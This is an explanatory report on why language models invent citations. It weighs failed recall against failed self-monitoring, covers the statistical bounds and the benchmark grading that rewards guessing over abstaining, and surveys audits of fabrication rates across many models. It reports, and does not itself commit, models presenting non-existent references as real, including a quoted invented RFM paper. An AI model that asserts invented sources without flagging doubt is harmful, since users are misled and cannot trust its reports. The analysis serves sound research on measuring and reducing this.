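# Invented Citations in Language Models: Failed Recall or Failed Self-Monitoring

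## What an invented citation is, and two failures that could explain it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When people ask for sources, these models sometimes give invented citations, which present papers, books or court cases that do not exist as if they were real. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets details wrong, such as the year or the list of co-authors. Researchers often call both "hallucinations", a word that covers nearly any false statement from a model. Invented citations have two competing explanations. The first is that the model fails to recall a source it stored during training. The second is that it produces a wrong source, and either no check catches the error or the check does not affect the answer.

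*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example from marketing. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often and for how much. The model returned a correctly formatted citation for a 2010 article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10.

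Much of the citation is made of real pieces. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real co-authors who published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2007, though the model gave both of them wrong initials. The title matches Fader, Hardie and Lee's (2005) "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis" up to the word "Using" (CLV is customer lifetime value). The journal is real too. Niimi found no source for the rest of the title or for the numbers, and does not trace Sciandra or Sikora to anyone. Still, the volume number is close. The journal had reached volume 14 in 2013, so at one volume a year, volume 12 is off by at most a year.

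Niimi interprets the invented citation as a blend of several genuine records. That seems likely, but the interpretation is based on the citation's resemblance to those records. We cannot tell from the output alone which training texts it came from.

### How a model writes a reference

Without a search engine or database, the model has only its weights, the very many numbers that training adjusted until the program predicted text well. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reference of n tokens is then a product of such steps:

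P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) · P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No factor in this product represents whether the work exists. A model can learn to give real works higher probability because they appeared often in its training data, but the procedure produces a complete citation whether or not a matching work exists. The order of generation also matters, because GPT-4.1 had already written four names and a year by the time it reached the title, and the title had to continue from those.

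This way of writing can work for ordinary prose, since an explanation of RFM analysis can be right in a hundred different wordings. A reference has only one right value in nearly every field, and every field has to be right at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how often models meet this requirement. They gave three models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for complete entries of nine fields in BibTeX, a standard format for references. Even with web search on, the models got 83.6% of the fields right but only 50.9% of the entries fully right. If errors were independent, only about one entry in five would have been fully right (0.836⁹ ≈ 0.20), so the errors cluster. In some entries the author, title and venue are all wrong, as if another work had been substituted for the paper, and in others a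 single field is wrong. The task is harder for a model that has no search and is given only a topic.

It is not always clear whether a citation is corrupted or invented. GPT-4.1 also gave Niimi a citation for a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with nearly the same author list as a famous 2020 article that has a shorter title. Niimi scored it as a real work with wrong details, but a stricter judge could call it invented.

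### Four steps at which it can go wrong

To give a correct reference, a model has to store the work's details in its weights during training (encoding) and retrieve them when asked (recall). If it retrieves the wrong details, it has to assess them as doubtful (monitoring) and act on that assessment by hedging, running a search or declining to answer (control).

A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to recall it when asked that way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to name Oasis may still be able to say where Oasis first played. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two failures, but they need different fixes. A missing fact calls for a larger model or more training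 data, while an unreachable one calls for changes to later training or more computation before the answer. To tell them apart, Calderon and colleagues give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the name. If the model can complete it, they count the fact as encoded.

Niimi reports no such test on the RFM reference, so we can't tell which failure explains it. GPT-4.1's weights presumably hold some trace of the Fader, Hardie and Lee article, since the model produced the article's first words. The full record may be missing from the weights, or it may be there but not retrievable with a prompt that names only a topic. The request was also open-ended, so any real paper on RFM analysis would have been a right answer, but the model gave none. If a user asks for a paper that nobody has written, better storage or recall can't help, and the only good response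 is to say that there is no such paper.

Monitoring and control can also fail separately. *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests for language models, separately measures whether a model can estimate its chance of being right and whether it acts on that estimate. Drawing on those results, *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) places the remaining problem in control, because models may carry signals about their own reliability without using them to decide what to do.

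### The object level and the meta level

The terms monitoring and control come from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), writing about human memory in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level and steers it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an activity at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Only the meta level has a model of the other level. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads and memorises at the object level while keeping track of how that is going at the meta level.

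Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as logically independent of control, because control by itself yields no information about the object level. They also describe a "spylike" arrangement with monitoring but no control, and give the example of a time traveller who can watch history but may not interfere with it.

In their account, a person retrieves a candidate answer and compares their confidence in it with a threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the person gives the answer. If it is below, they may search memory further or give up. A wrong answer is a commission error, and giving up is an omission error. An invented citation is therefore a commission error. The threshold shifts with rewards and penalties, and in people, at least, it can shift while memory stays the same. In studies that Nelson and Narens review, marijuana made people give more wrong answers without changing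 how many right ones they recalled. On Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall.

Applying this to language models takes some care. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition of metacognition for models; many papers use the word for little more than a model revising its own output. It is safest to use "object level" and "meta level" as names for two jobs, producing an answer and assessing it. The terms don't imply that a model has a separate part for each job, and one network may do both.

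Calderon and colleagues place the main fault at the object level, specifically in recall, because the leading models had stored nearly all the facts tested. *Position* (2026), an essay on memory in artificial intelligence, attributes hallucination to a lack of metacognition, the ability to tell what one knows from what one does not and to keep track of where the knowledge came from. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers have so far made models more accurate mostly by adding facts, and have done much less to make them aware of the limits of their knowledge. Gal Yona also co-wrote the paper by Calderon and colleagues, which suggests that the two diagnoses do not exclude each other.

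### Why both levels fail in every unflagged invention

The two failures can occur together, as a small table shows. Here, a model flags a doubt when it responds to it in any way the reader would see, such as by hedging, searching or refusing.

| | The model flags a doubt | The model flags no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It brings out a right source | Needless doubt about a good reference | Correct citation |
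| It brings out no right source | Caught error | Unflagged invention |

(Corrupted citations fall somewhere between the rows.) The harmful cases are all in the bottom right cell, where the object level has failed to produce a right source and the meta level has failed to flag the result. Correcting either failure would move the case to another cell. Every unflagged invention therefore involves both failures, so it makes no sense to sort these cases into recall failures and monitoring failures.

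Suppose a model answers 100 requests, produces no correct source for 40 of them, and flags 10 of those 40. That leaves 30 unflagged inventions. In general, the number of unflagged inventions is N · m · (1 − d), where N is the number of requests, m is the share with no correct source, and d is the share of those that the model flags. Halving m would reduce the 30 inventions to 15, and so would raising d so that the model flags 25 of the 40. The formula therefore gives no reason to blame one factor over the other.

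So "which failure dominates" has no answer until someone says what test would decide it, and at least three tests are in play.

Which fault is more common can depend on whether we compare counts or rates. Object-level faults will almost always be more numerous, because a model can only miss errors it has made. In the example, it makes 40 errors and misses 30 of them. Counting needless doubts as monitoring faults could change this comparison. Rates may also favour the opposite conclusion, since the object level fails on 40% of requests, while the meta level misses 75% of the errors it should have caught. A writer could therefore support either conclusion by reporting only counts or only rates.

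A more practical test is to compare how many invented citations each repair would remove. The result depends on which repairs exist and what drawbacks they have. The test has to split the object level into encoding and recall, because they need different repairs. It also has to count lost correct answers, because a model that declined every request would invent no citations.

Or one could look for the proximate cause, the last thing that went wrong before the reference reached the reader. This definition favours the meta level, because a final check comes last by definition. The order of events is also less clear in a model than in a person. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person has a whole candidate in mind before deciding whether to say it. A model that answers straight away outputs the first author before the title is determined, so it may have no finished candidate to check. Models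 that write out long reasoning first do have room for a check. To apply this test, one would have to know what information about the error was present in the network at the time.

### Measuring whether doubt falls in the right place

Judging the meta level requires some measure of its confidence, and there are two ways for confidence to be good. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. (Psychologists often call it resolution or sensitivity.)

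Suppose a list has ten references, five real and five invented. One model gives each reference a 50% chance of being real. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are real, but its confidence doesn't help identify the invented ones. Another model gives each real reference 90% and each invented one 60%. Its average confidence is 75%, but only 50% of the references are real, so it is overconfident, especially about the invented ones. Yet it ranks every real reference above every invented one, so dropping those below 75% would remove all the invented references and keep all the real ones.

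These two models need different repairs. The second has what control requires, so if it still prints all ten references, the fault lies in how it uses its confidence. The first lacks what control requires. Putting the same warning on every reference would be accurate on average but wouldn't help with any particular one. Nelson and Narens saw the second pattern in people, whose confidence can rank their answers correctly and still be too high for all of them.

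A common score for discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 50% model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the other scores 1. Yona and colleagues find that published values on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%.

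All this supposes that there is one confidence to measure. Researchers read it in three places:

- Token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions, among them the probability of a single token and the likelihood of the whole answer, with or without a correction for length.
- The model's words, which may be a percentage or a phrase, given along with the answer or afterwards in reply to a question about it.
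- Internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. For *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct and how confident the model would say it was.

Across 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak link, on average, between stated confidence and confidence computed from the model's output probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for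 stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would show its answer than whether the answer was right. Multiple-choice questions favor token probabilities, because the whole answer is one letter. A reference is dozens of tokens long, and a low probability may mean only that the title could have been worded another way.

The diagnosis therefore depends on whether we measure the model's activations or its words. If the activations distinguish real references from invented ones but the words do not, the information was present in the model but did not reach its output. If no measurement distinguishes them, the failure occurs earlier, in monitoring itself. Even a successful probe shows only that an experimenter can extract the information, and the model may not use it.

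## What statistical theory predicts

A language model could invent references even if its training data contained no errors and its training went as planned. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that such a model must invent one kind of fact at some minimum rate. Their result concerns base models, which have been pretrained to predict a very large body of text but have not gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

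Kalai and Vempala assume favorable conditions for the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and no prompt misleads the model. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work out the missing ones from those in the training data, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Whether 17 is smaller than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

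A model is "calibrated" here if, when statements it writes with about the same probability are grouped together, each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. This meaning differs slightly from agreement between confidence and correctness.

### A made-up corpus of references

Suppose a corpus contains a million mentions of scholarly works. Of these, 200,000 are the only mention of their work, and the other 800,000 go to 50,000 better-known works. How likely is it that the next mention from the same source refers to a work that the corpus lacks? Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, here 20%. To see why, take one mention out at random. It is new to the remaining 999,999 exactly when its work had no other mention, which happens 20% of the time. (The share is of mentions. Counted by works,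 80% of the 250,000 appear only once.)

At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be references that were not in its training data. The model has no way to distinguish the real ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous because plausible authors, titles and journals combine in many more ways than scholars have used. So nearly all of that 20% will be references to works that do not exist.

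Kalai and Vempala's inequality states this exactly. With probability at least 99%,

rate of invention ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, H the number of plausible false ones, and n the number of training documents. Say there are a million real works and a trillion plausible false ones, each mention has its own document, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The third term is then 0.0003 and the last is 0.007, so at least 19% of the references that the model writes are inventions.

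This version assumes that every unseen reference is equally likely to be real. That's doubtful, since a marketing professor is more likely to have written another marketing paper than one about beetles. A more general version lets an unseen reference be up to r times as likely to be real as the average one, and multiplies the third term by r. At r = 100 the guarantee falls to about 16%. At r = 1,000 the third term reaches 0.3 and the guarantee disappears, although more plausible false references would restore it.

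This bound can't be made much stronger in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that invents references no more often than the share seen once. With the made-up corpus, this model would have an 80% chance of picking one of the 250,000 works it has seen and a 20% chance of picking a random unseen reference.

I think this toy model is more relevant to failed monitoring than the bound is. It gives each seen work a probability of about 3 in a million, and each unseen reference about 2 in ten trillion. A threshold between those two numbers would flag every invented reference and none from the corpus. The model still invents a reference a fifth of the time, because nothing in it uses that difference. So a high rate of invention doesn't prove that the monitoring signal is missing or bad.

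Kalai and Vempala doubt that their bound explains invented references at all. Authors list their papers on CVs and web pages, and competing indexes copy them, so most works should appear in the training data several times. By that reasoning the share seen once is low, and a fifth is too high for a real corpus. They suspect limited capacity instead, since the weights have to hold a great deal besides article titles. Their argument is about whole references, though, and an obscure article's page numbers may appear in fewer places than its title. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training. (The measured link between a work's citation count and a model's accuracy about it fits either account.)

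### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of any kind. They start from a different task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a mixture of statements, half from real text and half picked at random from all plausible errors, and has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejects the rest. A calibrated model that does the job badly must also write many errors:

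err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the distribution of training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err = p̂(E) is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly, with the threshold at 1/|E|.
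- δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The proof has two cases, one for each way of mislabelling a statement. In the first, the model accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|. So the model writes each accepted error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test.

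Second, the model can reject a valid statement. If it rejects a share b of real text, this adds b/2 to err_iiv, because real text is half of the test. Calibration then requires that the share of the model's own output below the threshold be within δ of b. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

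A birthday that never appears in the training data can be used to check the inequality. If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364 and is rejected. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

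Pretraining tends to keep δ small. We can multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s equals δ in magnitude. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the inequality to several models that never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1, because real text rarely consists of that sentence. A model that repeats valid statements at random has δ = 0, provided that it has seen every valid statement. The made-up corpus doesn't contain every valid reference. A model that recites only references from that corpus gives them all of its output, but they account for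 about 80% of future mentions, so its δ is 0.2 and it is a worse predictor of text, even though it never invents a reference.

Besides missing data, limited capacity can make a model do badly at Is-It-Valid. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it, so its predictions are the same after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Since the correct continuation is "her mind" for one and "his mind" for the other, the model errs at least half the time across the two prompts. If invented references come from limited capacity, they are failures of encoding in this report's terms. The inequality can't confirm that, because it treats the model as a single distribution over text and doesn't separate references that the weights never stored from those that they stored but the prompt failed to bring out.

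The inequality implies that a calibrated model that judges validity badly must write errors, but a model can also write errors while judging well. The inequality therefore doesn't establish that poor monitoring causes invention. Suppose a model gives every real reference a probability above the threshold, but writes one particular false reference 30% of the time. Its δ is zero, and it passes Is-It-Valid almost perfectly, because if there are a trillion plausible errors, that reference makes up only one two-trillionth of the test. Monitoring in actual use is harder than Is-It-Valid, because a monitor has to catch the errors this model is likely to write, while the test draws errors at random, and most of those are ones the model would never write.

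A further theorem in the 2025 paper extends the seen-once bound to models that receive questions and may abstain. This version has a larger correction for sample size, equal to (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples the correction is 0.118, so a seen-once share of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples the correction is 0.005, and the minimum error rate is close to 20%.

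### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever a calibrated base model would spread its probability thinly over many answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way.

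Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability c of being right, a guess is worth on average

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is above t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy grading, the same guess is worth +0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, and the later version in *Nature* has 3.)

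Results for two of the company's own models, which appear in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), show how much the rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Rescoring those results per 100 questions gives:

| Scoring rule | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
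|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing (t = 0) | 22 | 24 |
| Errors cost 1 point (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Errors cost 3 points (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The model with almost three times as many errors scores higher on plain accuracy. If each error loses about a point or more, a model that abstained on every question would beat both. The penalized comparison isn't quite fair, since neither model was told about a penalty.

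The figures also bear on self-monitoring. If o4-mini had abstained at random on 52% of the questions, it would have given about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones per 100 questions. The newer model gave 22 right and 26 wrong at the same abstention rate. If the two models know roughly the same facts, which nobody has checked here, the newer one abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, so it must have had some usable signal of its own reliability.

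In Nelson and Narens's terms, accuracy grading sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Even a perfect monitor wouldn't help, because the model scores best by ignoring it. On this argument, the fault lies in control and with the people who set the incentives. Accuracy grading can also make the monitor look worse than it is, if post-training for such scores leaves the model's confidence less well calibrated than the base model's.

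I'm less sure how far the argument applies to references. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while an invented reference has almost none, so accurate grading offers hardly any reward for inventing one. The nine benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, science and code repair, so the argument covers citations only if a habit of guessing carries over from those tasks. Grading may also encourage invented references more directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adopts the grading argument and adds that language models used as graders favour long answers and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Such a grader would reward an invented reference as if it were real.

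### Objections and replies

*Innovation* (2026), a theory paper that uses Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it cited a real article that Wikipedia never mentions. The 2025 paper avoids this problem because its inequality holds for any division of statements into valid and invalid, provided that all the training text is valid.

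The other idealisations are easier to defend because they mostly make the model's task easier. If the model must err even with perfect data, errors in the data would probably make it err more. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some of the messiness of real text might help the model, and that their bound may not apply when a document contains several facts. The second concession matters for references because a bibliography contains dozens of facts.

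The bound does not apply to a model that abstains, as the theorists themselves point out. For this reason, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a table of stored answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The theorem still holds, but it explains less, because the bound covers only base models and the chatbots that people ask for references have all been through post-training. Something else has to explain why invented citations persist in those chatbots, and the grading argument has to supply much of that explanation.

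The papers prove that guessing is the best policy under binary grading, but they do not measure how much of a released model's guessing comes from that grading. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reply in the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their scores, so the scores shape the model indirectly. That seems right, but developers can resist the pressure when they want to, as OpenAI did when it released a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA and scores below its predecessor on accuracy.

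The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on the incentive to adopt a repair. It used four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This repair reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then added the scoring rule to the questions, a format they call an open rubric. According to Horokh and Rizzo, all four models abstained more often once the rule was stated, and the repair now raised the net score instead of lowering it.

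There is also some evidence from training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Guessing therefore responds to incentives, at least when the incentive is the training reward itself, which affects a model more directly than a leaderboard does.

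Yona and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why inventions persist. They conjecture that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, so abstaining always means withholding some correct answers, which developers are often unwilling to accept. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the best in their published range, cutting errors from 25% to 5% would mean losing about 28% of correct answers. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. If they are right, a new scoring rule would still help by making models abstain at a sensible threshold, but much of the remaining problem would be poor self-monitoring. When a model has good reasons to abstain, it should lose few correct answers if the grading explanation is right, but many if Yona and colleagues are right.

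## How often models invent citations, in tests and in published work

Post-trained chatbots still often invent references when they have no search tool. Walters and Wilder (2023) made one of the first counts, in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*. They had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

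Later audits don't show the rate of invented citations falling steadily with each new model, but they are hard to compare because the rate depends on what researchers ask for and what they count as invented.

### Thirteen models, from 14% to 95%

Rao and Callison-Burch put the rates in earlier work at 14% to 95%. Both ends of that range come from *GhostCite*, a benchmark in which Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models for references in 40 areas of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. Their software searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), in Google Scholar and on the open web, and counted the reference as invented if it found no title at least 90% similar. The researchers then checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

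The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, invented 14% of its references. GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max came next, at 21% to 24%. GPT-5 invented 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, Grok-4-Fast 80% and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B 95%. Half of the 331,809 references that the software could read were invented.

Xu and colleagues turned on a setting for web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs behind these rates. The setting made no consistent difference, but they warn that the third-party service they used may not have activated the models' own search tools.

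Asking for references in batches probably raises the rates. If a model can recall eight real papers in some area and the user wants 30, it has to stop at eight or invent the other 22. The rates also varied by area. The average across models was 29% for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries, and even DeepSeek ranged from 3% in computer vision to 53% in the catch-all category for other computer science. The date a model gave a reference also strongly predicted whether it was invented. Models invented 28% of the references they dated 2000 and 99% of those they dated 2025. Most of these models can have seen little or nothing from 2025 in training.

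### Counting corrupted citations as invented

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models in four fields. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and the rest on authors and year. Naser classed references scoring below 80 as hallucinated. Under that rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

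Most of the references behind those rates are probably real works with wrong details. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references from that band, 71 were genuine. Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower figures are closer to what this report calls a rate of invention.

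Naser's rates for individual models may also be too low as measures of free recall. Naser asked for either "recent" or "seminal" papers and reports hallucination rates of 74.1% and 55.0% respectively. The overall rate of 41.7% is below both, so it can't be an average of the two. It may include another part of the experiment, in which models picked five papers from a list that Naser supplied and had little opportunity to invent anything. If so, this would lower the rates of the two GPT-5 models most, because they gave only about half as many references as the others, so picks from the list could make up more of their total.

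Put side by side, the two audits give GPT-5 a rate of 51% and its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini a rate of 11%. It is unlikely that the smaller model knows the literature better. Naser's instructions told models to cite only papers they were confident exist, while Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number. Rankings shift as well. Grok came near the bottom in *GhostCite*, but Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, place Grok and DeepSeek ahead of ChatGPT on a set of 400 references. (Consumer chatbots often search the web, so that ranking may not be about recall at all.)

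Newer versions of a model don't reliably invent fewer citations. The rate Naser measured fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser cutoff, both changes are much smaller but go in the same direction.

The audits agree that invented references are unstable across runs. In Naser's data, 29% of the references that a model gave in only one of three identical runs matched real works, compared with 89% of those it gave in at least two. Picks from the supplied list would exaggerate this difference, but Xu and colleagues also found that real references recur across runs much more than invented ones do. Someone with no database could therefore discard many of the inventions by repeating a prompt and dropping the references that appear only once.

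### Famous papers and the details that go wrong

In a much smaller study, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct, 68 cited real works but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known work.

Niimi then measured how closely each citation of a real work resembled the true record, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the work's citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted line is

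similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 · ln(citations)

so a tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20. Niimi uses citation count as a stand-in for how often a record appeared in the training data, which outsiders can't count directly.

This correlation leaves out the 17 invented references, because a work that doesn't exist has no citations. It shows that widely cited real works are reproduced more accurately, which is only indirect evidence about invention. Niimi also split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct). The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. But if Niimi entered the invented works as having zero citations, all 17 would fall in the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and much of the gap would disappear.

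Niimi reports that GPT-4.1 begins to move from piecing records together to recalling them at about 90 citations, and reproduces them almost word for word above 1,248. The lower threshold is the midpoint of a smooth fitted curve, so the change there is gradual. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper among the near-perfect records, so near-perfect recall was possible from about 1,200 citations but not assured. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong last author, year and venue for a paper with 12,218 citations, and the wrong authors, year and venue for another with 3,143.

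Accuracy also improves at different citation counts for different details. Among the 68 partly wrong citations, titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to blogs and discussions mentioning a paper's title and lead author, while page numbers appear almost only in reference lists. As with the RFM reference, Niimi did not test whether the missing details were encoded, so this could be a failure of encoding or of recall.

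The year was unrelated to citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a plausible year for the topic rather than recalling it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints alongside the true record, GPT-4.1 had changed the year to 2023. The model may have copied the sample's year, or changed an older paper's date so that it would count as recent. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that every reference Grok gave on artificial intelligence was invalid, and that most combined parts of example papers in the prompt.

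Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, so the model could have flagged doubt about a page number while still giving the title. Niimi does not report how often it did this, and concludes that the required format "effectively" ruled out an answer of "I don't know". That is true of whole references, since the prompt asked for five, but not of single fields. One of the invented references, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", appears in the paper with no volume or page numbers. If those blanks signal uncertainty, GPT-4.1 flagged it for the numbers but still supplied four authors, a title and a journal for an article that doesn't exist. However, articles newly published online often lack these numbers, so GPT-4.1 may have been imitating references to such articles. Counting the blank fields in correct, corrupted and invented references would help distinguish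 between these explanations.

### What happens when the request changes

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, varied the request and kept the questions the same. They put 144 research questions to four models without search, each with five versions of the instructions:

- The baseline version asked for a paragraph with exactly five references.
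- The year-window version also required publication dates within a set period, typically about five years long and always ending in 2025.
- The survey version asked for an overview of three or four approaches, with eight references.
- The non-disclosure version told the model not to claim access to documents from its training.
- The combined version applied all three constraints and asked for eight references.

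The table gives the share of references that their software could match to a real work.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Year window | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

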